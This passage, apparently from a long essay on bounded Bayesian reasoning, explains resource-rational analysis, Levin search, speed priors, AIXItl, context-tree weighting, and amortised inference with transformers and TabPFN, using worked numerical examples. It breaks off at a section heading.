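Another reply is to adopt resource rationality as the standard. Levy says this changes the question, because the best use of limited resources depends on a person's goals, while Bayesian epistemology is about what the evidence supports. Lieder and Griffiths are inconsistent about whether they are proposing such a standard. They call their approach a methodological device and deny that it is a new standard for judging people, but Levy quotes them describing resource rationality as "a more realistic normative standard". In their response to commentators, they settle on the weaker claim that they are "offering a methodology" for understanding somewhat suboptimal minds.

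### Can the assumed costs explain anything?

Like Halpern and Pass's model, resource-rational analysis can make almost any behaviour look optimal if a researcher assumes suitable costs. This is a risk because the method's last step is to revise the assumptions when the predictions fail. Lieder and Griffiths welcome their commentators' suggestion to limit which constraints a researcher can assume.

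The best defence is to set the costs in advance, as the bus experiments did, but experimenters don't control every cost. In the first experiment, 100 points were worth one cent, so a penalty of 30 points a second was $10.80 an hour. A participant who could earn that much elsewhere had about as much reason to hurry even when there was no time penalty. If people adjusted too little in that condition, a defender could attribute this to boredom or the value of participants' time. The direction of the changes is therefore a better test than the size of any one adjustment.

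The approach can also show that people fall short of the best strategy. Lieder and Griffiths report that in perception experiments, people gather more evidence before deciding than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. In planning tasks, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and their planning steps matched the best strategy about 55 per cent of the time. A computer search for the best strategy in a gambling task found one that psychologists hadn't described, which is to look only at what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and take the first that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this strategy in the situations where it was best. The approach couldn't have predicted this if it only adjusted its assumptions about the time and effort that thinking takes after the fact.

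### Are there priors in the head?

Some doubt that people represent probabilities at all. Icard lists three reasons: such a representation would be too complex, people's opinions are too imprecise, and their judgements are often incoherent. A complete table for just 30 yes-or-no facts would need over a billion entries, and few people could say whether their probability of rain tomorrow is 0.62 or 0.63. Icard replies that a probability can be a tendency to produce certain samples, with no stored number. This answers the first two objections quite well. It also makes incoherent judgements less surprising, since each may come from a small sample, but it doesn't make them coherent.

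In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis thinks that sampling is now assumed too readily. When the frequencies of people's answers match the posterior probabilities, this is weak evidence that people are approximately rational, because an agent without limits would always choose the most probable answer. Under some limits on memory, though, matching can be the better strategy. A simple non-Bayesian rule can also outperform approximate Bayesian inference that uses the same resources.

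Davis's main complaint is that these models leave out where the representation comes from. Suppose you are watching someone in a shopping centre and want to predict their next step. A typical model gives you a list of the shopper's possible goals, a prior over those goals, and the assumption that people mostly take the shortest path. You then only have to infer the goal and predict the step. A real observer also has to work out which goals and paths are worth representing, and a representation that makes one inference easy may make another hard. Davis therefore wants researchers to look for the best combination of representation and algorithm, instead of fixing the representation and optimising only the algorithm.

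## Priors chosen so that inference stays cheap

Designers of artificial agents can also choose a prior partly to reduce the computation that inference requires. They might keep every program as a hypothesis but give slow programs less weight, or discard most hypotheses and keep a set for which exact conditioning is quick.

### Levin search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described Levin search, a way to solve any problem whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the method runs every program at once, gives a program of l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of all the steps, and checks each program's output. Levin search thus divides up computing time using the same weights that Solomonoff's prior uses as degrees of belief.

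An ordinary computer can't run infinitely many programs at once. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version that works in rounds:

1. Start with a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of up to log₂ t bits for t × 2^(−l) steps, where l is the program's length.
3. Stop if a program has printed a correct answer.
4. Otherwise, double t and go back to step 2.

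Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets about one step in a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so the parallel version takes about 1.05 billion steps in all. In the version with rounds, the program first gets enough time when the budget reaches 2³⁰ steps, which allows it 1,024. All the rounds up to that point take at most about 2.1 billion steps, or about two seconds on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. If the program were 60 bits long, the parallel version would need about 36,500 years on the same computer.

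The search would find a 10-bit program that takes a million steps at about the same time as the 20-bit program that takes a thousand. A thousandfold increase in speed therefore makes up for ten extra bits of length. Levin's complexity measure, Kt, expresses this by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which gives about 30 for both programs.

The factor of a million is large, but *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out that it doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If some 20-bit program factors numbers of any length in polynomial time, Levin search does too. Chedid notes that if P equals NP, Levin search already finds solutions to NP-complete problems in polynomial time, even if nobody knows which program produces them. The constant factor could still make the search useless in practice.

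Experience can reduce the constant. In 1985 Solomonoff suggested storing solutions to earlier problems and referring to them by short names. If a 60-bit program could be rewritten in 24 bits this way, the search would be about 69 billion times faster. *The New AI* discusses a related method that adjusts the programs' weights after each solved problem. Each search is close to optimal for the current weights, but the adjustments may not be optimal. In this setting, a better prior shortens the search, so an agent that learns its prior does part of the inference in advance.

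Hutter's paper also covers problems whose answers are hard to check. The algorithm uses 10 per cent of its time to list proofs that some program solves the problem within some time limit, 10 per cent to calculate those limits, and 80 per cent to run the program with the best limit so far. On large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, provided the time limit is quick to calculate. But it also has a start-up time that doesn't depend on the input, which doubles with each extra bit of the proof and exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps for a proof of 1,000 bits.

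### Speed priors

Levin search needs to find only one program that works, but a Bayesian predictor has to average over all the programs that fit the evidence. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior", which carries Levin's trade-off between length and time into the average. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study Schmidhuber's prior and a simpler variant:

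S(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)) / time(p, x), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Here time(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Dividing by it means that doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Without the division, this is Solomonoff's prior M.

This can reverse a prediction. In the earlier example of a 10-bit program that prints 0 next and a 13-bit program that prints 1, Solomonoff's prior gave 0 a probability of 8/9. If the shorter program takes 64,000 steps and the longer one takes 1,000, the variant gives 0 a probability of 1/9. Schmidhuber's original prior gives 1/2, because it in effect counts length twice.

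Schmidhuber intended the speed prior as more than a way to save computation. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* applies it to the history of the universe and argues that, in the long run, only continuations that fast programs can compute are probable. Read this way, the speed prior is a claim about how the world works, and it could be false even if it makes inference easier.

Filan and colleagues proved the first general bounds on how well such priors predict. For a sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, the argument for Solomonoff's bound still works, with an extra term for the running time. If a 1,000-bit program takes n² steps to print the first n symbols, the predictor's total error over those symbols is at most 1,000 ln 2 + 2 ln n. After a million symbols, this bound is about 721, compared with 693 for Solomonoff's predictor. Penalising slow programs therefore adds little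 to the error on sequences like these.

Their variant also works for random processes, if a program can estimate the probabilities in polynomial time. Let L be the expected loss, over n symbols, of a predictor that knows the true process. The variant's extra loss is at most 2D + 2√(LD), where D grows at most in proportion to log n. If L were 10,000 and D were 25, for example, the extra loss would be at most 1,050. For Schmidhuber's original prior, they could prove a useful bound only for sequences without randomness.

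Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy, but the computation may take a very long time. Filan and colleagues give these upper limits:

| Prior | Time for any string | Time if a polynomial-time program prints the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's original | Exponential | Polynomial |
| The variant | Doubly exponential | Exponential |

Even the polynomial entry has a large constant factor. The work grows in proportion to 2^(2l), where l is the length in bits of the program that prints the sequence, so a program of only 20 bits multiplies the work by about a trillion.

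No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time on every sequence. Suppose a polynomial-time program could compute the variant. We could then use it to build, also in polynomial time, a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. By the bound above, the predictor should make few mistakes on this sequence, but it is wrong on every symbol, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to any predictor that learns every polynomial-time sequence. A predictor needs more computing power than it takes to generate the sequences it can learn, much as a logical inductor needs more than its traders.

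In 1989 Vladimir Vovk avoided this obstacle by fixing a polynomial limit. His predictor runs in polynomial time and learns processes that are simple enough and fast enough to stay within the limit. But the designer has to choose the limit before seeing the evidence, and the predictor may fail on any process that exceeds it.

### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* builds it from programs that choose actions, instead of programs that predict the environment. Along with each action, a program must give a rating, which is its estimate of the reward it will get. Hutter's construction has two stages:

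1. Before acting, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs of at most l bits for which it finds a proof that they never overrate themselves, judged by the universal prior.
2. At each step, it runs all these programs on the history so far, for at most t steps each, and takes the action with the highest rating.

Each decision takes up to about 2^l × t steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, that is again about a billion. The first stage takes much longer, with a running time that grows as k² × 2ᵏ, where k is the maximum proof length in bits. Even at 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, it takes around 10³⁴ steps, or some 400 million years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. A useful proof would probably be much longer.

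Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as intelligent as any program within its limits, but his proof ranks programs by the ratings they can justify, not by the rewards they earn. A program that acts brilliantly but can't justify a high rating will lose to a mediocre one that can. AIXItl may also switch programs halfway through a plan. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game, which is usually difficult.

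AIXI can learn to decrypt messages from very few examples, because a short program can factor the public key and then decrypt. That program is extremely slow, but AIXI ignores running time. Hutter calls this separation of "data efficiency from computation time efficiency" one of the key insights behind the theory. AIXItl could in principle factor the key during its set-up, but Hutter concedes that no practical set-up time would be long enough.

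### Context-tree weighting

Context-tree weighting, by contrast, considers only one narrow family of hypotheses, but it averages over all of them exactly and quickly. In each hypothesis, the probability of the next bit depends only on the last few bits, and how many matter can vary. For example, rain tomorrow might depend on today's weather and, if today is dry, on yesterday's too. You can draw this hypothesis as a tree with three leaves, one for "rain today", one for "dry today, rain yesterday" and one for "dry on both days".

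Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, describe the method in full. It stores one complete binary tree of some depth D, and each node stands for a context, which is a particular run of recent bits. The root stands for the empty context, so it covers all the evidence. Each node counts the zeros and ones that have followed its context. After a zeros and b ones, its own estimate that the next bit is a 1 is

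(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, the exact Bayesian prediction under a prior over the coin's bias that favours extreme values. After three ones and no zeros, it gives another one a probability of 7/8, whereas treating all biases as equally likely gives 4/5. Multiplying a node's successive estimates gives P_kt, the probability the node assigns to all the bits that have followed its context.

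Each node then calculates a weighted probability, P_w, from its own value and those of the two nodes below it, whose contexts go one bit further back:

```
At the deepest nodes:   P_w = P_kt
At every other node:    P_w = 1/2 × P_kt + 1/2 × P_w(child 0) × P_w(child 1)
```

The first half covers hypotheses in which looking further back makes no difference, and the second half covers those in which it does. Each child's P_w is a sum over all possible trees below it, so multiplying the two sums covers every combination. At the root, P_w is the probability of all the evidence, averaged over every tree of depth at most D. This is P(E), the denominator in Bayes' rule, which can require a huge count in other models.

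The recursion also fixes the prior over trees. Each decision to stop or branch halves the weight, except at the maximum depth, where the tree has to stop. The weather tree has five nodes, so if the maximum depth is at least three, its prior probability is 1/32. Larger trees generally get less weight, so the prior keeps some of Solomonoff's preference for simplicity.

Suppose the depth is 1 and the bits so far are 0101010. The first bit only supplies a context. The root has seen three zeros and three ones among the rest, so its P_kt is 5/1,024. After a 0, the next bit was a 1 all three times, so that node's P_kt is 5/16, and the same goes for the zeros after a 1. The root's weighted probability is therefore

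1/2 × 5/1,024 + 1/2 × 5/16 × 5/16 = 105/2,048

The tree that uses the last bit contributes 100 of those 105 parts, so its posterior probability is 20/21. The probability that the next bit is 1 is 7/8 under this tree and 1/2 under the other, so the average weighted by posterior probability is 6/7.

With a maximum depth of 1 there are only two trees, so listing them would be just as easy. A tree of maximum depth D either stops at the root or has two subtrees of maximum depth D − 1, so the number of trees is one more than the square of the number for D − 1. This gives 1, 2, 5, 26 and 677 trees for depths 0 to 4. At depth 4, an update changes only the 5 nodes on the path from the root to the new bit's four-bit context, out of 31 in the whole tree, and gives the exact average over all 677 trees. At depth 96, an update changes 97 nodes and averages over a number of trees that has about 10²⁸ digits.

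This resembles exact inference on networks with low treewidth, since the model's structure lets one sum small parts separately. The tradeoff is that the prior gives no weight to most of what might be true. Solomonoff's predictor would soon predict the binary digits of π, because a short program prints them, but context-tree weighting would keep giving probabilities of about 1/2, because as far as anyone knows, recent digits of π don't help predict the next one.

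### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that uses context-tree weighting in place of AIXI's universal prior. It keeps a separate context tree for each bit of its percepts and includes its past actions in the contexts.

The agent updates these trees exactly but plans by sampling. Before each action, it simulates hundreds or thousands of futures. In each one, it mostly picks actions that did well in earlier simulations, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. It draws the resulting percepts from its context trees, bit by bit. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it acts at random until a fixed horizon and records the total reward. Its estimates converge on the exact values as the number of simulations grows.

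The researchers tested the agent on nine problems, giving it no model of the rules to start with. In Tiger, for instance, one door hides a tiger and another hides gold. Opening the wrong door loses 100 points and opening the right one wins 10. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe scores −6.5 points on average, but after two matching reports it scores about 6.7, so the agent has to learn to keep listening. In Extended Tiger, the agent begins in a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up to open a door.

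The agent came close to the best possible performance on eight of the problems. The table gives the experience and thinking time it needed and its average reward per step. The last column gives results for a simpler planner that tries each possible first action and then acts at random.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Seconds per decision | Average reward | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
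| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5 million | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Extended Tiger, the two versions had the same prior, experience and number of simulations, but one won points and the other lost them, only because they used the model differently to plan. On most of the other problems the planner hardly mattered. Veness and colleagues think this is because those problems depend more on learning an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead.

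The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the agent can't see the whole maze. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and nobody knows the best strategy. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but it didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It improved with more experience and with more simulations.

The agent did at least as well as two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever Veness and colleagues could run them. But they chose the context depth and planning horizon for each problem, and they had to make the agent act at random during learning because it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead. An agent that could plan over its whole lifetime would explore whenever the information was worth it. They don't expect their agent to cope with real images or sound, which no context tree of manageable size could predict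 well.

Progress since then has been mostly theoretical. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still describes practical approximations to AIXI as a key area of interest and cites this agent as its example. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves guarantees for agents that use approximate universal predictors. These guarantees assume that the approximation is already good, the training data cover the relevant situations, and the agent plans well. They don't cover how a bounded agent could meet those conditions.

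### A worse description that works better

Solomonoff's prior describes the world far better than a set of context trees does, because it includes every computable pattern. But an agent that has ten seconds to decide is far better off with the context trees, because it can use them in that time. A prior that describes the world less well can therefore be more useful to an agent. Martin Wainwright found a similar result for models learned for use with approximate inference.

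The narrower prior sometimes predicts better too. Veness and colleagues prove that a Bayesian mixture's expected total squared error is at most the sum of two terms, for whichever hypothesis makes the sum smallest:

−ln(prior probability of the hypothesis) + how far the hypothesis is from the truth

The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts data from another. For the weather tree, the first term is only 5 ln 2, or about 3.5, and the second grows slowly as the agent learns the tree's probabilities. A universal prior also spreads its weight over every other kind of program, so it may give the same hypothesis much less weight. But if the world doesn't fit any tree, the second term can keep growing forever, and no amount of evidence will correct the mistake.

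On the behavioural reading, MC-AIXI-CTW has its prior because it bets exactly as someone with that prior would. Someone who thinks of a prior as a statement of belief may object that nobody believes the world is a context tree, so the agent only acts as if it had that prior, and its real beliefs are those of its designers. The objection does show that the prior mixes information about what the world is like, which is all an ideal agent would need, with information about what the agent's computer can do.

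A designer can also widen the prior gradually. Veness and colleagues note that one can combine any two mixtures by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. The agent then has to update both, so a new family of hypotheses is worth adding only if it improves predictions enough to justify the extra computation.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a way to measure how an agent's starting knowledge and its work can replace each other. It defines the complexity of a task, for a given amount of work, as the length of the shortest extra input an agent needs to reach a required standard. For example, an agent with time for twenty divisions can factor 8,051 without extra input, but an agent with time for only one must be told which divisor to try.

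### Why should a usable prior fit the world?

In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, says that whether anyone could compute what an idealised agent would do depends on the prior. With Solomonoff's prior, nobody can. With a version that limits the programs' resources, it is possible but takes a very large amount of computation. It takes only polynomial time if the prior covers just worlds with a fixed number of states, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Kosoy says much is unknown about which priors between these cases allow efficient computation.

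Kosoy's research programme, which *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023) traces back to 2018, also raises the question of why a prior simple enough for a bounded agent to use should work in the real world. One answer is that evolution produces animals with many different simple priors, and those with unsuitable priors die out, leaving animals whose priors suit their surroundings.

But evolution could find a good simple prior only if one existed, so we also need to explain why one exists. For an agent with unlimited computation, we have a partial explanation. If the laws of physics are simple, a short program describes them, and a simplicity prior gives that program substantial weight before the agent observes anything. No similar argument is known for bounded agents. They may be unable to work out what the laws imply, and a prior they can use may not include the laws at all.

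A world with simple laws can still be too hard for a bounded agent to predict. If every observation were the output of a good cipher with a short key, Solomonoff's predictor would make few errors, because a short program generates the whole sequence, but a bounded agent would do hardly better than guessing. Our world is evidently not like this, since animals learn a great deal with small brains, but the simplicity of its laws doesn't explain why.

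Researchers also disagree about whether a theory of intelligence has to explain this success. Some hold that an agent only needs to do well on average over the worlds that are likely under its prior. Others reply that the theory should show why intelligence works in this world, since an agent with a simple prior can do very badly here. AIXI does so when a dogmatic prior stops it from trying anything new. On this view, rationality may require some optimism from the start. The first people to experiment with electricity, for example, did not know enough physics to rule out a catastrophe, but they had few other ways to learn.

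Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that evolution can't produce a useful prior from nothing. They imagine creatures that each compute a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same set of numbers. One number comes up each day, and only creatures that return it unchanged survive. Suppose the initial population contains every possible function equally often, and the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. All the survivors handle those three numbers correctly, but when 0 comes up on the fourth day, only one in 19 of them survives, as expected by chance. Selection has acted like conditioning a uniform prior, under which a function's outputs on some numbers give no information about its outputs on others.

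They point out that real populations don't start this way. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that small circuits can compute turn up more often than others. Small circuits also take little work to run, so chemistry may have favoured priors that organisms could use with the resources they had. This would help explain where usable priors came from, but not why the world contains so many patterns that small circuits can predict.

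## Inference done in advance by training

An agent can also do much of its inference before any question arrives. Amortised inference means training a fast mapping from evidence to answers, so that each later answer takes little computation. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads one large payment over the years in which it benefits. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) contrasts amortised inference with the standard ways of approximating a posterior, which start from scratch for every new dataset.

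### Training on simulated evidence

The designer needs only a sampler and a neural network. Training repeats these steps, often millions of times:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior.
2. Generate some data from it.
3. Hide one item of the data and show the network the rest.
4. Adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives the hidden item a slightly higher probability.

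Suppose the hypotheses are the possible biases of a coin, all equally likely, and the sampler tosses each simulated coin four times. The network takes the first three tosses as input and predicts the fourth. In a million rounds, about 250,000 begin with three heads, and in about 200,000 of those the fourth toss is also heads. So after three heads, the network's best prediction is a 4/5 probability of heads.

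"Best" here means having the lowest loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The usual choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. If it gives heads a probability of q after three heads, its average loss is −(4/5) ln q − (1/5) ln(1 − q). This is 0.69 when q is 1/2 and 0.64 when q is 0.95, and it reaches its minimum of 0.50 when q is 4/5. For any number of tosses, the same reasoning gives

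(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

This is the exact Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior, although nobody gave the network Bayes' rule or the bias of any coin.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove that this works for any prior with a sampler. Let p(· | D) be the posterior predictive distribution after data D, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Let q(· | D) be the network's prediction. Then

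average loss = average over D of [ entropy of p(· | D) + KL divergence between p(· | D) and q(· | D) ]

The entropy measures the uncertainty that even an ideal agent would have, and training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only when q equals p. The network therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only if it gives the Bayesian answer for all data the sampler can produce. The designer never has to calculate P(E), because the proportions in the simulated data already reflect it.

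### Two sources of error

The proof describes the best possible network, which training may not find. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) states that an exact match requires a network that can represent the Bayesian answer and training that reaches it.

The game with two hidden primes shows how demanding these conditions can be. A sampler can produce as many products as needed, with their factors, so a designer can train a network to name the factors. Two-digit primes have only 231 products, so the network could memorise them all. With thousand-bit primes, it would almost never see the same product twice, so it would have to discover a fast way to factor. The right factors still give the lowest loss, but nobody knows how to build a network of feasible size that finds them.

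The other source of error is data unlike the training draws. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. The coin network would keep giving heads a probability of about 1/2, and so would the exact formula, because the prior contains no hypothesis in which one toss affects the next. Neither a larger network nor a cleverly chosen prompt would help. Genewein and colleagues point out that no prompt can make a Bayesian predictor assign any probability to a hypothesis that its prior ruled out.

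A network can also make mistakes on unfamiliar data that exact inference would avoid. The formula works for a thousand tosses as well as for three, but a network trained only on sequences of three may give wrong answers for a thousand, because training never corrected its errors on longer sequences.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows how the two sources of error combine. Let η be the network's average shortfall from the ideal predictor in training, measured in bits. If the network later meets tasks in the same proportions as in training, its extra total squared error is at most η ln 2 on average. If some tasks become more common, but none by a factor of more than C, the limit is

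ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(C × η))²

The comparison is with an ideal predictor whose prior matches the new proportions. Some values are:

| Largest increase in how common a task is (C) | Limit for a perfect network | Limit when η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 27.7 |

A designer who cares about a family of tasks that makes up a thousandth of the training data could raise its share to a tenth. That would lower the limit for those tasks from 27.7 to 3.2, provided the network learned the new mixture as well as the old one.

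### From coin tosses to context trees

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether real networks come close to the ideal. They trained recurrent networks, which read data one item at a time and carry a memory forward, on 14 kinds of task with known best answers. In ten, the network predicted the next observation. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines, so it had to balance playing the machine that seemed better against learning about the other. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from an ideal agent's.

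Mikulik and colleagues also compared the trained network's memory with that of an ideal agent. An ideal coin predictor needs to store only how many heads and how many tails it has seen. The researchers trained extra networks to translate the ideal agent's memory into the trained network's memory and back, and found that each system could approximately simulate the other. A close match between memories is weak evidence on its own, because untrained networks often matched about as well. But the translated memories also had to produce the right predictions, which is a stricter test.

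Müller and colleagues used transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They began with Gaussian processes, a family of priors over curves for which an exact answer exists, and the network's predictions nearly matched that answer. When they also made the smoothness of the curves uncertain, the answer no longer had a formula. The network came closer to the correct predictions than two standard methods did. Excluding training time, it was over 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

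In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences from random context trees and compared the networks with context-tree weighting. After 64 million training sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer matched the exact predictions of context-tree weighting, and the largest recurrent network came close. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the recurrent networks did better. Context-tree weighting works at any length because its updating rule doesn't depend on the length of any training sequences.

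The same researchers also tried to approximate Solomonoff induction by training networks on the outputs of random programs. Each program could run for at most 1,000 steps and print at most 256 symbols, so the networks learned a prior with limits on computation rather than Solomonoff's own. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned helped on other tasks. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's predictions, so the researchers couldn't compare the networks' predictions with the exact answer. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

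### Predicting a column of a table

Many practical problems involve filling in a column of a table, such as whether each borrower will repay a loan. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents a transformer called TabPFN that does this in a single pass. Its prior is a program that generates tables. The program draws a random network of causes and effects, gives each link a random function, adds noise and uses some of the resulting values as columns. It also leaves some entries blank, because real tables have gaps. Training used about 100 million generated tables and took two weeks on eight graphics processors.

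The researchers tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They scaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. The strongest conventional competitor without tuning was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees:

| Task | TabPFN, untuned | CatBoost, untuned | CatBoost, tuned for up to 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a category (29 datasets) | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.822 |
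| Predicting a number (28 datasets) | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.875 |

TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per dataset to predict categories and 4.8 seconds to predict numbers. With half the rows, it did as well as the next best method with all of them. A good prior should reduce the amount of data needed, so this result supports both the designers' guesses about real tables and their method of inference.

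Two weeks on eight processors is 2,688 processor-hours, equal to 672 four-hour tuning sessions, though the comparison is rough because the tuning ran on different hardware. Training therefore saves computing time overall only if people use the network on many datasets. It also saves time on each dataset but not on each prediction. With a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, TabPFN takes 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, while CatBoost, once fitted, takes 0.0002 seconds. Making 72,000 such predictions one at a time would take TabPFN four hours, as long as one tuning session.

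Later versions accept larger tables. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, recommends version 2.5 for up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and advertises a model for tables of 10 million rows. But the advantage over older methods depends on the data. A 2026 comparison on medical records, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, found that the older methods did as well.

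### Do transformers track the posterior?

Researchers can check how close a network comes to the Bayesian answer only with priors simple enough for exact inference. Nobody knows the exact posterior for TabPFN's prior, so good predictions on real tables don't show that the network is close to it.

*Universal priors* (2026) reports such a check. A transformer had to estimate hidden quantities without knowing which of 2, 5 or 10 possible distributions they came from. The researchers chose distributions for which even the exact Bayesian estimator made sizeable errors, so that a poor approximation wouldn't look good just because the problem was easy. The difference between the transformer and the exact estimator was small compared with those errors. In earlier experiments, reported in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a transformer also approximated the Bayesian predictor,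 but less well as the data had more dimensions and the prior had more components.

Large language models are harder to test because nobody can write down the prior that their training text represents, but some tests work for any prior. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more observation. For example, after three heads the coin formula gives 4/5. Another head would raise this to 5/6 and a tail would lower it to 4/6. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 4/5 × 5/6 + 1/5 × 4/6 = 4/5. Genewein and colleagues cite Falck and others, who found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models.

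Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a network that has reached the lowest possible loss, and real models haven't. This defends the theorem, but it also means the theorem alone can't show that any particular language model is Bayesian. The evidence for close agreement with Bayesian behaviour comes mostly from networks trained on data from a single known prior.

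### When many hypotheses remain open

A transformer passes every token, or item of its input, through the same number of layers, so it uses nearly the same amount of computation for each token, although some predictions are much harder than others. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a problem when many hypotheses still fit the evidence, because a Bayesian prediction has to average over all of them.

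They tested this with about 12,000 hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between hidden states and print symbols. The network received symbols from one machine, but not the machine's identity, and predicted the next symbol. The machines shared many parts. The researchers could compute the exact Bayesian prediction at every step.

The transformers matched the exact prediction at first, drifted away from it over the next few symbols, and then slowly came closer again as evidence accumulated. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that the networks memorise what usually follows the first few symbols. With an alphabet of ten symbols, for example, there would be only 100 possible two-symbol beginnings but a million six-symbol ones, so memorising soon becomes impossible, while a great many machines may still fit the sequence. Later, the evidence has ruled out most of the machines and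 prediction is easy.

The gap appeared in all four sizes of network, and extra training on short sequences didn't remove it. But the gap shrank as the networks grew, so a shortage of capacity could explain much of it. A large enough network could evaluate all 12,000 hypotheses in a single pass. The argument is more convincing for problems with far more hypotheses than any network could handle at once, like the possible factors of a large number.

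### Extra computation at answer time

Gagnon and colleagues also built a predictor that can do more computation on harder questions. One network guesses which machine is producing the symbols, and another predicts the next symbol assuming the guess is right. Averaging the predictions from repeated guesses approximates the Bayesian average. If the correct probability of a symbol were 60 per cent and each guess led to a prediction of either 0 or 100 per cent, the typical error would be about 22 percentage points with 5 guesses and 7 with 50.

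For a small network with 1.1 million weights, each increase in the number of guesses brought the predictions closer to the exact answer. With five guesses, it did about as well as an ordinary network with 6.3 million weights. That comparison overstates the method's advantage because it doesn't count the guessing network, which the researchers deliberately made larger than necessary. For their largest predictor, the method gave worse results than a single pass, however many guesses they used. They suggest that the single pass was already so accurate that it was hard to improve on, though they don't rule out engineering problems.

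Extra computation can also allow longer chains of reasoning. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a network might need s layers to imitate a program that runs for s steps, unless it finds shortcuts. A language model that uses chain-of-thought reasoning writes out intermediate results and reads them back, so it can take more steps without more layers. To factor 8,051 by trial division, for example, a network that has to answer at once must fit all the divisions into its layers, but one that writes down each result can continue until a division comes out exactly. A network that can keep computing in this way faces the earlier problem of deciding when more computation is worthwhile.

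The results of inference can also be used for training. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, used a neural network to suggest promising moves and a search to look further ahead. Training the network to predict the search's results improved later searches, because the network could then produce immediately what had previously taken a long search to find.

### What the trained network possesses

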